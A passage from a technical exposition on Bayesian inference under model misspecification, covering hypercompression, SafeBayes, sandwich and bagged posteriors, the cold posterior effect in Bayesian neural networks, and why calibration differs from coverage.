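The theorem requires a single closest parameter inside the region that the prior allows. Suppose an analyst believes that a coin's heads probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability, but the coin is in fact fair, so both values are equally wrong. After 10,000 tosses, the posterior odds favour one of them by more than $2^{50}$ to 1 in about 80% of data sets. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in the technical-report version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use this example to show that a posterior can overwhelmingly favour one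 value even when neither is closer to the truth.

Brunel studies the case where the model contains the true distribution but the prior excludes it, as in the earlier example of a coin with heads probability 0.6 and a uniform prior on $[0,0.5]$. The likelihood is still rising at 0.5, so under the posterior, the parameter's distance below 0.5 is approximately exponential with mean $2.5/n$. The posterior is therefore not normal, and its width shrinks like $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$.

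### When the closest parameter is the wrong target

Correct coverage of $\theta^*$ is useful only if the analyst wants to know $\theta^*$. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and an analyst who wants to estimate the mean fits the double-exponential density $\tfrac12e^{-|x-\theta|}$. Here, minimising $K$ minimises the expected absolute error $E|X-\theta|$, so $\theta^*$ is the median, about 0.69. The posterior concentrates there, so in large samples its intervals almost never contain the mean.

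In this example $V$ and $J$ both equal 1, so the 95% intervals cover the median 95% of the time, and comparing the two matrices would not reveal a problem. *The Learning Rate Is Not a Constant* (Vrugt and Diks, 2025) builds diagnostics from the mismatch between $V$ and $J$. A mismatch is evidence of misspecification, but as this example shows, agreement does not establish that the model is right or that its parameter means what the analyst thinks.

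Linear regression is more favourable in this respect. If the model contains the true regression function and only its noise assumption is wrong, the closest distribution has the right coefficients, and its noise variance equals the average squared error of its predictions. An analyst who wants good predictions therefore has good reason to hope that the posterior will concentrate on it.

### Linear regression with unequal noise

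In the journal version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) constructed a case where this hope fails at moderate sample sizes. They considered linear models with the first $p$ of 50 candidate features, for every $p$ from 0 to 50, and put priors on $p$, the coefficients and the noise variance. Every model assumed the same noise variance for all observations.

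The data violated that assumption. For each observation they tossed a fair coin. On heads, all the features and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the features were independent standard normal variables and

$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\varepsilon,\qquad\varepsilon\sim N(0,\tfrac1{20}).$$

The best distribution in the model uses the first four features, with coefficients of 0.1 and noise variance $1/40$. In a control experiment, every observation came from that distribution. The points at zero look harmless because they lie on the true regression function and none is an outlier.

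With a fixed number of features and very large $n$, Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem implies a modest loss of coverage. Only half the observations carry information about a coefficient, and their noise variance is twice the fitted variance. The sandwich variance of a coefficient is therefore twice its posterior variance, so a 95% credible interval has about 83% coverage.

The results were much worse at smaller sample sizes, where the posterior favoured models with many unnecessary features and understated its prediction error. Up to about 100 observations, the squared prediction error, averaged over the sample sizes so far, was about three times that of the best predictor. Standard Bayesian inference performed very well in the control experiment. Doubling the number of candidate features to 100 made almost no difference in the control experiment but considerably delayed recovery in the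 experiment with unequal noise.

With a finite number of features, the posterior eventually recovers, so the experiment does not contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from the delay that with infinitely many features the posterior might never recover. They have not proved this for linear regression, but Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved inconsistency for a related, more artificial classification problem.

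### How mixing bad models can beat a good one

A Bayesian prediction averages the densities given by many parameter values, and the average may not belong to the model. In a small example, half the time $x=0$ and $y=0$. Otherwise $x$ is 1 or $-1$ and $y\sim N(0,1)$. The table gives the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the observed $y$, so lower is better.

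| Predictive distribution | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Best single line: slope 0, noise variance 0.5 | 1.07 |
| Slope 0.8, noise variance 0.25 | 1.87 |
| Slope $-0.8$, noise variance 0.25 | 1.87 |
| Equal mixture of the two sloping lines | 0.89 |

Each sloping line predicts badly, but their mixture predicts better than the best single line because its variance can change with $x$, which no single member of the model allows. At $x=0$, where the data have no noise, the two lines agree and the mixture's variance is only 0.25. At $x=\pm1$ they disagree, and the mixture's variance is $0.25+0.8^2=0.89$, close to the true value of 1.

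Bayes' rule rewards this. The evidence for a model is the product of its predictive densities for each observation given the earlier ones:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid M)=\prod_{i=1}^np(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},M).$$

Each factor is a mixture over the current posterior. With few observations, the posterior of a 50-feature model is still widely spread, so the model can gain more evidence than the four-feature model even though most of its individual coefficient vectors are worse. The two slopes in the table cancel in the average prediction, but the errors in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment do not, and the average prediction there is wrong away from zero. Once the data determine all 50 coefficients, the mixture is close to a single distribution and its advantage disappears.

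Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect *hypercompression*. In one run, after about 90 observations, the total log loss of the Bayesian predictions was more than 30 units lower than that of the best single distribution in the model. If the model and prior were correct, the probability of beating the true parameter by at least $K$ would be at most $e^{-K}$, or about one in ten trillion for $K=30$.

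A theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that, even when the model is misspecified, Bayesian predictions have a total log loss nearly as low as that of the best single distribution. For a single distribution in the linear model, nearly optimal log loss implies nearly optimal squared error. This implication fails for mixtures, so Bayesian predictions can have excellent log loss but poor squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore see no problem with standard Bayesian inference if the analyst cares only about log loss.

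Bochkina suggests that informative priors contributed to the failure. Part of the argument concerns a prior setting that the 2017 article prints as 40 but the 2014 report gives as $1/40$, which is too small to matter much after 100 observations. Bochkina's version of the data lacks the points at zero and makes the noise variance independent of the features, which removes the pattern that the mixture exploits. In the 2014 report, most other priors failed too, though one from the earlier literature worked well until Grünwald and van Ommen increased the share of points at zero. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing the features, including cross-validation, also had serious trouble with these data.

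The example is deliberately extreme. The same effects appear on a smaller scale when the easy points are close to zero rather than exactly at zero.

### The same failure in neural networks

In 2021 Yijie Zhang and Eric Nalisnick extended the analysis to Bayesian neural networks. They found the same inconsistency when they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. They did not find it with variational inference, possibly because that method's simpler family of distributions cannot spread over enough different functions to form a mixture that outperforms the best single function.

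That would be a fortunate side effect of a poor approximation, and we can learn little about uncertainty from it. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that the variational posterior also becomes normal around the parameter closest to the truth, but its width need not match the sandwich variance. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested variational inference and three other common approximations on simulated regression and real image classification. The approximations updated inconsistently, and when data arrived in sequence they lost information from the older data. Success in Zhang and Nalisnick's test is therefore no evidence that variational inference handles misspecification correctly in general.

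### Sandwich-adjusted posteriors

The most direct correction replaces the posterior covariance with an estimate of the sandwich covariance. The analyst averages the curvature and the squared score over the observations to get $\hat V$ and $\hat J$, and reports $N(\hat\theta_n,\hat V^{-1}\hat J\hat V^{-1}/n)$. For the noisy instrument, $\hat V=1$ and $\hat J$ is close to 4, so the interval becomes about $\bar x\pm3.92/\sqrt n$ and has 95% coverage. Bochkina cites a result that, in large samples, decisions based on such an artificial posterior have lower risk than decisions based on the ordinary one.

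The correction restores coverage of $\theta^*$ if the theorem's conditions hold and there are enough data to estimate both matrices. The simple average for $\hat J$ also relies on independent observations. With more parameters than observations, $\hat J$ cannot have full rank. In a neural network where different weights give the same function, $V$ has no inverse, so the sandwich covariance for the weights does not exist.

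Replacing the posterior with a normal distribution also discards its shape and any remaining information from the prior. Vrugt and Diks therefore modify the Markov chain that samples the posterior, so that its spread matches the sandwich covariance. Earlier methods either multiply the log-likelihood by one number or transform the parameters so that the log-likelihood has the right curvature. Vrugt and Diks instead let the scaling depend on the direction in parameter space. In a model of rainfall and river flow, they found that standard Bayesian inference underestimated the uncertainty and that their method widened the intervals. They acknowledge that the parameters of a wrong model may have no physical meaning.

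### A learning rate on the likelihood

A simpler change is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the *learning rate*:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid X)\;\propto\;p(X\mid\theta)^\eta\,\pi(\theta).$$

With $\eta<1$ the data get less weight, and the limiting posterior covariance grows from $V^{-1}/n$ to $V^{-1}/(\eta n)$. The prior still washes out if $\eta$ is fixed, but more slowly. For the noisy instrument, $\eta=1/4$ gives a variance of $4/n$ and exact coverage in the limit. Setting $\eta>1$ makes the posterior narrower, as in the "cold" posteriors that some researchers regard as a sign of misspecification in neural networks.

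With several parameters, one number usually cannot correct every interval. In a quadratic approximation, the rate needed in direction $u$ is

$$\eta(u)=\frac{u^TVJ^{-1}Vu}{u^TVu}.$$

If we fit a normal model with unknown mean and variance to double-exponential data with variance 1, correct limiting coverage requires $\eta=1$ for the mean and $\eta=0.4$ for the variance. Bochkina lists three published rules for choosing a compromise between these values. The table shows the limiting coverage of 95% intervals under each rule.

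| How the analyst chooses $\eta$ | $\eta$ | Coverage, mean | Coverage, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the largest eigenvalues of $\eta V$ and $VJ^{-1}V$ | 1 | 95% | 78% |
| Match their traces | 0.8 | 97% | 83% |
| Average the eigenvalues of $J^{-1}V$ | 0.7 | 98% | 86% |
| Correct the variance alone | 0.4 | 99.8% | 95% |

Grünwald and van Ommen use the learning rate for a different purpose, to make the posterior concentrate on the best distribution. Their theory asks for a rate small enough that

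$$E_{P_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_\theta(X)}{p_{\theta^*}(X)}\Big)^\eta\Big]\le1\quad\text{for every }\theta .$$

The modified posterior is then the ordinary posterior of another model that contains the truth, so the usual consistency results apply. The analyst can't check this condition directly, because it involves the unknown $P_0$. Choosing $\eta$ to maximise the evidence doesn't work, because the mixtures that cause the trouble increase the evidence.

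Their *SafeBayes* algorithm therefore scores each rate by predicting every observation from the earlier ones. For each prediction, it averages the log loss over parameter values drawn from the posterior, instead of taking the log loss of the averaged density, so mixing cannot improve the score. In a version of the experiment with polynomial features, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well from 100 observations. In the main experiments, it greatly outperformed standard Bayesian inference on the data with unequal noise and did slightly worse when the model was correct.

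SafeBayes requires extra computation because it needs a posterior for every candidate rate at every sample size. A smaller rate $\eta$ also slows learning by a factor of about $1/\eta$. The convergence proof assumes a bound on the ratios between the model's densities. Linear regression with normal noise does not satisfy this assumption, so the evidence for SafeBayes in regression is experimental.

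SafeBayes is not designed to achieve correct coverage. For the noisy instrument with a flat prior, the posterior mean is $\bar x$ at every learning rate $\eta$, and a smaller rate only makes the posterior draws more scattered. SafeBayes would therefore set $\eta=1$, and the coverage would stay at 67%.

### Bagged posteriors

*Bagging* uses resampling instead of the two matrices. Peter Bühlmann proposed it for posteriors in 2014, and Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller later developed the theory. The analyst draws $M$ observations with replacement from the data, computes the posterior, repeats this many times and averages the resulting distributions. The variance of the average has two parts, the typical variance within one posterior and the variance of the centres between posteriors. In large samples this gives

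$$\frac{V^{-1}}{M}+\frac{V^{-1}JV^{-1}}{M}.$$

With $M=n$, the variance is always larger than the sandwich variance. For the noisy instrument it is $5/n$, and the 95% interval covers the true value about 97% of the time. If the true variance is 1, so that the model is correct, the coverage is about 99.4%. With $M=2n$, the 95% intervals have exact coverage when the model is correct, but only about 88% coverage for the noisy instrument.

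Bagging with $M=n$ therefore protects against intervals that are too narrow, but makes them unnecessarily wide when the model is right. It needs no derivatives and corrects every direction at once. However, it assumes that resampling imitates the way the data arose, which ordinary resampling does not do for dependent observations such as a time series. It also multiplies the computation by the number of resampled data sets, which is a serious burden for a large neural network.

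### Changing the target

All three corrections leave the centre of the posterior near $\hat\theta_n$ in large samples. For the waiting times they would still produce intervals around the median, and an analyst who wants the mean has to change the model or the loss. One option is to replace the negative log-likelihood with a loss whose minimiser is the quantity of interest. With the squared error, the posterior is proportional to

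$$\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n(X_i-\theta)^2\Big)\,\pi(\theta),$$

which centres on the sample mean with variance $1/(2\eta n)$. The waiting times have variance 1, so $\eta=1/2$ gives intervals that cover the mean 95% of the time in large samples. The analyst still has to estimate that variance from the data to find the right $\eta$. Even with a free choice of loss and learning rate, Grünwald and van Ommen's 2017 supplement to the article concludes that some problems of misspecification remain beyond this approach.

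## Trained neural networks: posterior temperature, approximation and calibration

A learning rate above 1 makes a posterior narrower than Bayes' rule does. Researchers who work with Bayesian neural networks often narrow the posterior on purpose, because the predictions improve. They raise the whole posterior, prior included, to the power $1/T$:

$$\pi_T(w\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\big(p(\text{data}\mid w)\,\pi(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

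The number $T$ is the *posterior temperature*. Bayes' rule uses $T=1$, and a posterior with $T<1$ is *cold*. With a $N(0,\tau^2)$ prior on each weight, cooling has the same effect as counting every observation $1/T$ times and reducing the prior variance to $T\tau^2$. As $T$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the posterior's peak.

Cooling the posterior can leave predictions almost unchanged while reducing coverage far below the nominal level. With 10,000 coin tosses and a flat prior on the probability of heads $\theta$, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is the posterior mean, which stays within 0.0001 of the observed share of heads at every $T\le1$. But the posterior standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the 95% interval for $\theta$ covers the true value about 46% of the time at $T=0.1$ and 16% at $T=0.01$.

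### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared temperatures on two standard tasks. They used ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, to classify CIFAR-10 images (50,000 training images), and a text classifier to judge whether IMDB film reviews were favourable (20,000 training reviews). Every weight had a $N(0,1)$ prior. They sampled the posterior with *stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which resembles ordinary training with added noise and estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. For the images, they ran 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks.

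At $T=1$ this average predicted worse than a single network trained by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual method. Below $T=0.1$ the image classifier's accuracy and log loss improved considerably, and even at $T=0.0001$ it outperformed both the $T=1$ average and the single network. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved calibration on both tasks.

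Wenzel and colleagues first suspected that the sampler caused the effect. They tested it on small networks with data generated from the prior itself, where $T=1$ has to be best on average, and it was. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower but more accurate method, gave almost the same results there. On the real tasks, the effect remained when they changed the batch size, and $T=1$ still did worse when they extrapolated to infinitely many sampled networks.

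The prior looked more suspicious, because image classifiers drawn from the $N(0,1)$ prior tend to give the same few classes high probability whatever the image. But no prior variance that Wenzel and colleagues tried removed the effect. They also reasoned that the prior's influence falls like $1/n$, so a bad prior should do most harm with few data. This is the intuition behind the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, and it is a poor guide for a network whose weights the data do not determine. When they tested this with small training sets, the $T=1$ posterior held up better than SGD on images but worse on reviews.

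### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and data augmentation

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with far more computation. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors, using 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 images. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 networks from each and keeping the next 240. Each network took about 70,000 gradient calculations over the full training set, so the total was equivalent to more than 60 million passes of ordinary training.

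At $T=1$ the sampled networks together classified 89.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for an average of 50 separately trained networks. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and found the best accuracy and log loss at $T=1$, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated.

Izmailov and colleagues traced much of Wenzel and colleagues' result to *data augmentation*, in this case randomly flipping and cropping the training images, as most practitioners do. They reran the earlier sampling code with and without this step, for two ways of normalising the signals inside the network.

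| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior helped only when the training images were augmented. A plausible reason is that the network is trained on many versions of each image, while the posterior gives them the combined weight of one observation. A cold posterior partly makes up for this by counting the data several times.

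Augmentation cannot fully explain the effect. The film-review experiment used none, and its results seem to have depended on the sampler's settings. Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$ with the earlier code's default settings, compared with the 81% that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Seth Nabarro and colleagues later found that the effect can persist on images even when the likelihood accounts for augmentation in a principled way.

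In the long runs, most weights contracted little, with a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's, much as in the smaller networks with redundant weights. The prior family made little difference to accuracy on the reviews, which was 86.6% with a normal prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two normals and 86.9% with a logistic prior.

### Did the chains sample the posterior?

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq thinks they did not. He expects exact Bayesian updating to generalise at least as well as SGD, and reads the paper as finding the opposite. A problem with the sampler is then the likely explanation, and the paper's own convergence check seems to support this.

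That check is $\hat R$, which compares the variance of the samples pooled across chains with the average variance within one chain. A value near 1 means the chains agree. Izmailov and colleagues calculated it for the predicted class probabilities and found values below 1.1 for 91% of them on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the reviews. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large. Bushnaq objects that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so agreement between predictions is not enough. The chains might be moving quickly between regions and spending too little time in the large ones, where the simpler functions are.

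On ordinary test images the sampled networks beat SGD by six percentage points, so the premise is mostly wrong. They did poorly only on corrupted images, with 70.9% accuracy against 71.0% for SGD and 77.0% for the 50 separately trained networks. Exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee good accuracy on corrupted images, because they do not come from the training distribution. The random weights attached to dark corner pixels would hurt accuracy under the exact posterior too.

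The proposed mechanism is also unlikely. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's accept/reject step preserves the exact posterior, so a chain that moved freely between regions would visit each in proportion to its probability, which already accounts for its volume. If a chain cannot move between regions, however, its starting point determines which ones its samples represent.

Bushnaq is right, though, that similar predictions do not prove convergence. All three chains could miss the same region, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. But predictions can be correct even when $\hat R$ is large for the weights. In the product model with $ab=1$, for example, one chain could stay among the positive weights and another among the negative ones. $\hat R$ would then be large for $a$ but near 1 for the slope, and both chains would predict correctly.

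A more direct check compares one chain's predictions with those of the other two combined. The predicted class matched for 94% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the total variation distance between the predicted probabilities averaged 0.074. Some of that difference arises because each chain has only 240 networks. The runs are therefore good evidence that a careful sampler predicts well at $T=1$, but weaker evidence about the exact posterior.

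### Wrong priors and wrong likelihoods

If the prior and likelihood were correct and the computation exact, a posterior temperature of $T=1$ would give the best predictions on average. If $T<1$ gives better average predictions, at least one of these conditions fails.

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) tested the prior in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. They first trained networks by SGD and found that the weights in fully connected networks had heavier tails than a normal distribution. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, neighbouring weights within a filter were correlated. They then sampled the posteriors under priors with these features, using stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo with five chains of 2,700 passes for each setting.

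With heavy-tailed priors, fully connected networks made fewer errors at $T=1$ on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and cooling no longer helped and sometimes hurt. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the correlated prior also improved performance, but the cold posterior effect became slightly stronger. A bad prior is therefore a good explanation of the effect in the fully connected networks, but it is doubtful as an explanation for ResNet-20.

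This way of choosing a prior is somewhat circular, since Fortuin and colleagues took inspiration from weights that SGD had found on the same kinds of data. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also raises the question of whether a prior should imitate the heavy tails or counteract them.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, blames the likelihood instead. People who assemble image collections discard ambiguous pictures. Suppose they keep a picture only if $S$ people independently give it the same label. If the model gives that label probability $p$, the probability that all $S$ people choose it is $p^S$, and the log-likelihood should be

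$$\log p^S=S\log p .$$

The usual likelihood counts each picture's label once, even though $S$ people agreed on it. Raising the likelihood to the power $S$, which corresponds to $T=1/S$, corrects this. Curation alone could explain a best temperature below 0.1 only if more than ten people had agreed on every picture.

Wenzel and colleagues had doubted that the likelihood was the cause, because SGD works well with the same one. This argument is weak because multiplying the log-likelihood by $S$ changes the posterior's width but doesn't move the likelihood's maximum. A method that looks for the maximum can therefore succeed even if the likelihood has the wrong scale.

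Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, gives an example of both faults. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied networks that predict the future reward of each action. They used no data augmentation, yet performance improved as they lowered the temperature. The trained weights had heavier tails than the usual normal prior, and using a heavier-tailed prior helped. The prediction errors also failed tests for the normal distribution that the likelihood assumes. It is hard to say how much of the effect each fault caused.

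### When the approximation causes the effect

A cold posterior effect can also occur when the prior and the likelihood are both correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* for linear regression with *mean-field variational inference*, which approximates the posterior with a distribution in which all the parameters are independent. That distribution is too narrow, but its predictions on inputs like the training data are underconfident.

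The argument is short. Let $\Sigma$ be the exact posterior covariance and $\Lambda=\Sigma^{-1}=X^TX/\sigma^2+I/\tau^2$. The mean-field covariance $S$ is diagonal, with entries $1/\Lambda_{jj}$, so $\Lambda S$ and $\Lambda\Sigma$ both have trace $d$. Subtracting one trace from the other gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^T(S-\Sigma)x_i=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-\operatorname{tr}S\big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

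The left side is the excess predictive variance at the training inputs, and the right side is proportional to the variance that mean-field inference removes from the parameters. So the more mean-field inference underestimates the parameter variance, the more it overestimates the predictive variance at those inputs.

The earlier example of two identical inputs extends to $d$ of them. Every input vector is the unit vector $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$ or its negative, with $n=100$ and $\sigma=\tau=1$. The exact predictive variance is $1/(1+n)$ along the data and 1 perpendicular to them, whereas the mean-field variance is $1/(1+n/d)$ in every direction. The table gives the coverage of mean-field 95% intervals for $x^T\theta$, averaged over the prior.

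| Coefficients | Exact variance along the data | Mean-field variance | Coverage along the data | Coverage at a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 99.4% | 22% |
| 1,024 | 0.0099 | 0.911 | nearly 100% | 94% |

With 1,024 coefficients, the mean-field prediction is still close to the prior, although the exact posterior is concentrated near the correct answer. As $d$ grows, the mean-field variance converges to its prior value. This limit requires the length of each input vector to stay fixed. If the size of each coordinate stayed fixed instead, the variance would still fall as data accumulated.

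Setting the posterior temperature to $T$ multiplies the mean-field variance by $T$. Matching the exact posterior variance along the data requires $T=0.50$ for the two-coefficient model and $T=0.011$ for the larger one. Matching it at a right angle to the data requires $T=51$ and $T=1.1$, respectively. No single temperature is right for both directions, and cooling the two-coefficient model to $T=0.50$ lowers its coverage at a right angle to the data from 22% to 15%.

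Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in regressions on real data with 500 bell-shaped features. Mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones at temperatures below 1 on familiar inputs and at higher temperatures, often above 1, on unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence from neural networks is preliminary. They trained two networks on the same one-dimensional data, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16. This mechanism cannot explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who did not use mean-field inference.

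### Four priors and seven methods

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) varied the prior and the approximation together. They used convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, without augmentation. The priors were normal, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy, whose tails differ greatly. The temperature ran from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, with three random seeds for each setting.

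Two of the seven methods were versions of mean-field inference. A third was a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations between weights and replaces the network with its linear approximation at the peak. The other four were *particle methods*, which train a small group of networks together and keep them from all finding the same solution. Two do this by pushing the networks' weights apart, and two by pushing their outputs apart.

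Within each method, the curves for the four priors largely overlapped. They separated most clearly for one particle method on FashionMNIST, but even that gap was small compared with the differences between methods. Both mean-field methods improved markedly with cooling but performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had good log loss but poor calibration. The particle methods often matched or beat SGD and changed little with temperature, although those that separate outputs were somewhat more sensitive. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the method first, then tune the temperature, and consider simple prior families last.

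This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence of prior washout, because Cheng and colleagues neither varied the amount of data nor computed an exact posterior. They kept each prior's scale fixed. All four prior families are symmetric about zero and treat the weights as independent, so with the same architecture they may favour fairly similar functions. Cheng and colleagues also chose the training settings separately for each prior by validation accuracy, which could hide some of the differences between priors.

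Methods with similar test scores can also produce different posteriors. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, one sampler that used less compute than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo came within 0.01 percentage points of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the two methods predicted different classes for 7% of the images.

The approximation may itself hide the prior's effect. Heavy-tailed priors mattered when Fortuin and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling, but made little difference in their supplementary experiments with mean-field inference.

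### Wide networks that ignore the data

Mean-field inference can also fail in the opposite way to washout, giving predictions that reflect the prior rather than the data. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* for networks of any depth whose activation function does not change too steeply and is *odd*, meaning that $\psi(-z)=-\psi(z)$, as the hyperbolic tangent is. With normal noise and a fixed data set, the best mean-field predictions converge to the prior's predictions as the width grows, whereas the exact posterior of the same network converges to a Gaussian process that depends on the data.

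The identity activation shows why. Take the network

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{j=1}^M a_j u_j\,x$$

with $N(0,1)$ priors and one observation, $y=1$ at $x=1$, with noise variance 0.01. The exact posterior mean at $x=1$ is about 0.99 when $M$ is large. Mean-field inference minimises the expected misfit plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. Let $m_j$ and $k_j$ be the means it gives to $a_j$ and $u_j$. Because the weights are independent, the mean of $f(1)$ is $\sum_j m_jk_j/\sqrt M$. The divergence is at least $\tfrac12\sum_j(m_j^2+k_j^2)$, which is at least $\sum_j m_jk_j$, so

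$$\text{mean of }f(1)\;\le\;\frac{\text{divergence}}{\sqrt M}.$$

If the approximation stays at the prior, its expected misfit is $E(1-f(1))^2/0.02=100$ and its divergence from the prior is zero. The best approximation minimizes the sum of the two, so its divergence is at most 100. The predicted mean is therefore at most 0.1 with a million hidden units, and it goes to zero as the width grows.

The exact posterior can fit the observation with less divergence by correlating $a_j$ and $u_j$ within each pair, which mean-field inference does not allow. A correlation of about $1/\sqrt M$ in each pair raises the mean of $f(1)$ to 1 at a total divergence of only about one half.

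In an experiment with two observations, at $-1$ and $+1$, networks with more than a thousand hidden units had a mean prediction within about 0.01 of the prior's. Coker and colleagues' general bounds are much looser, too loose to be of much use for networks of ordinary width. The theorem also does not extend to the ReLU, whose average output is positive even when its incoming weights are centred on zero. Small shifts in the outgoing weights are then enough to fit the data, although Coker and colleagues give an example in which a ReLU network still underfits.

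### Predictions that sharpen while the weights spread out

In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) observed a different mismatch between weights and predictions. They studied *graph neural networks*, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input, on six sets of molecular properties. They trained every layer except the last in the ordinary way, and gave the last layer's weights $N(0,1)$ priors and a mean-field posterior.

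In the data set they describe in most detail, the average posterior standard deviation of these weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%. Over the same range, prediction errors and predictive uncertainty both fell. If $z_i$ are the features that the earlier layers compute and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviations of the output weights, the variance of a prediction is approximately

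$$\sum_i z_i^2\sigma_i^2 .$$

Suppose two features both equal 1 and their weights each have standard deviation 0.05. The predictive standard deviation is then 0.07. If further training changes the features to 1 and 0 and the weights' standard deviations to 0.03 and 0.19, the average standard deviation of the weights rises to 0.11, but the predictive standard deviation drops to 0.03. Choi and colleagues found this kind of shift towards features with well-determined weights, and predictive uncertainty increased when they added a penalty against it.

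The result does not contradict the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which concerns a fixed parameter. Here the features change with every training set, so the output weights do not keep the same meaning. The reported uncertainty also leaves out uncertainty about the features, so it may be too small.

### Calibration is not coverage

Most of these studies judge uncertainty by *expected calibration error*. To compute it, the analyst groups test cases by the probability that the network gives its chosen class, compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. As in logistic regression, a low average error guarantees nothing about any particular case. For example, on a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated even though it cannot tell the classes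 apart.

Measuring coverage would require knowing the true probability $p_0$ of a particular label for a fixed image. One would draw many training sets, compute a credible interval for that probability from each, and count how many of the intervals contain $p_0$. CIFAR-10 provides only one label per image, so $p_0$ is unknown. Even if it were known, repeating the long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs a hundred times would be infeasible.

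Wenzel et al., Izmailov et al. and Cheng et al. all measured accuracy, log loss and calibration error on test sets. Fortuin et al. checked calibration on rotated digits, where heavy-tailed priors made it worse for MNIST and better for FashionMNIST. Odgers et al. measured how far mean-field predictions were from those of the exact posterior, and Coker et al. measured how far they were from the prior's predictions. Choi et al. report better "structural calibration", by which they mean that uncertainty is higher where training data are sparse. None of these studies estimated the coverage of a fixed true quantity.

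The closest thing to a coverage test is a small experiment by Izmailov and colleagues. They drew the weights of a network with three hidden layers from the prior, generated 120 noisy observations from it, and ran two chains with the correct prior and noise level. In both chains, the true function lay within three posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean. A coverage rate can't be estimated from one function and one data set. Repeating the experiment with the same function and fresh noise would estimate coverage for that function. Drawing a new function each time would only estimate coverage averaged over the prior, which exact inference already guarantees will equal the credible level.

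## Single quantities of interest: when credible intervals regain their coverage

Freedman's coverage failure concerned the squared error summed over a whole sequence of means. Analysts often want only one number from an unknown function, such as its average over a region or the effect of a drug on a population. A *functional* is a rule that turns the unknown parameter into such a number. A credible interval for a functional can have correct coverage even when credible sets for the whole parameter do not.

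### Averages of an unknown function

In the *white noise model*, an analyst observes an unknown function at every point of an interval, with noise added. This is equivalent to Freedman's sequence of means, with observations $\bar y_i\sim N(\theta_i,1/n)$ and priors $\theta_i\sim N(0,\tau_i^2)$. A linear functional is a weighted sum $\psi=\sum_i a_i\theta_i$. Its posterior is normal with mean $\sum_i a_iw_i\bar y_i$, and the two relevant variances are

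$$\text{posterior variance}=\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2w_i,\qquad \text{sampling variance of the posterior mean}=\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2w_i^2 ,$$

where $w_i=n\tau_i^2/(1+n\tau_i^2)$ is the shrinkage factor.

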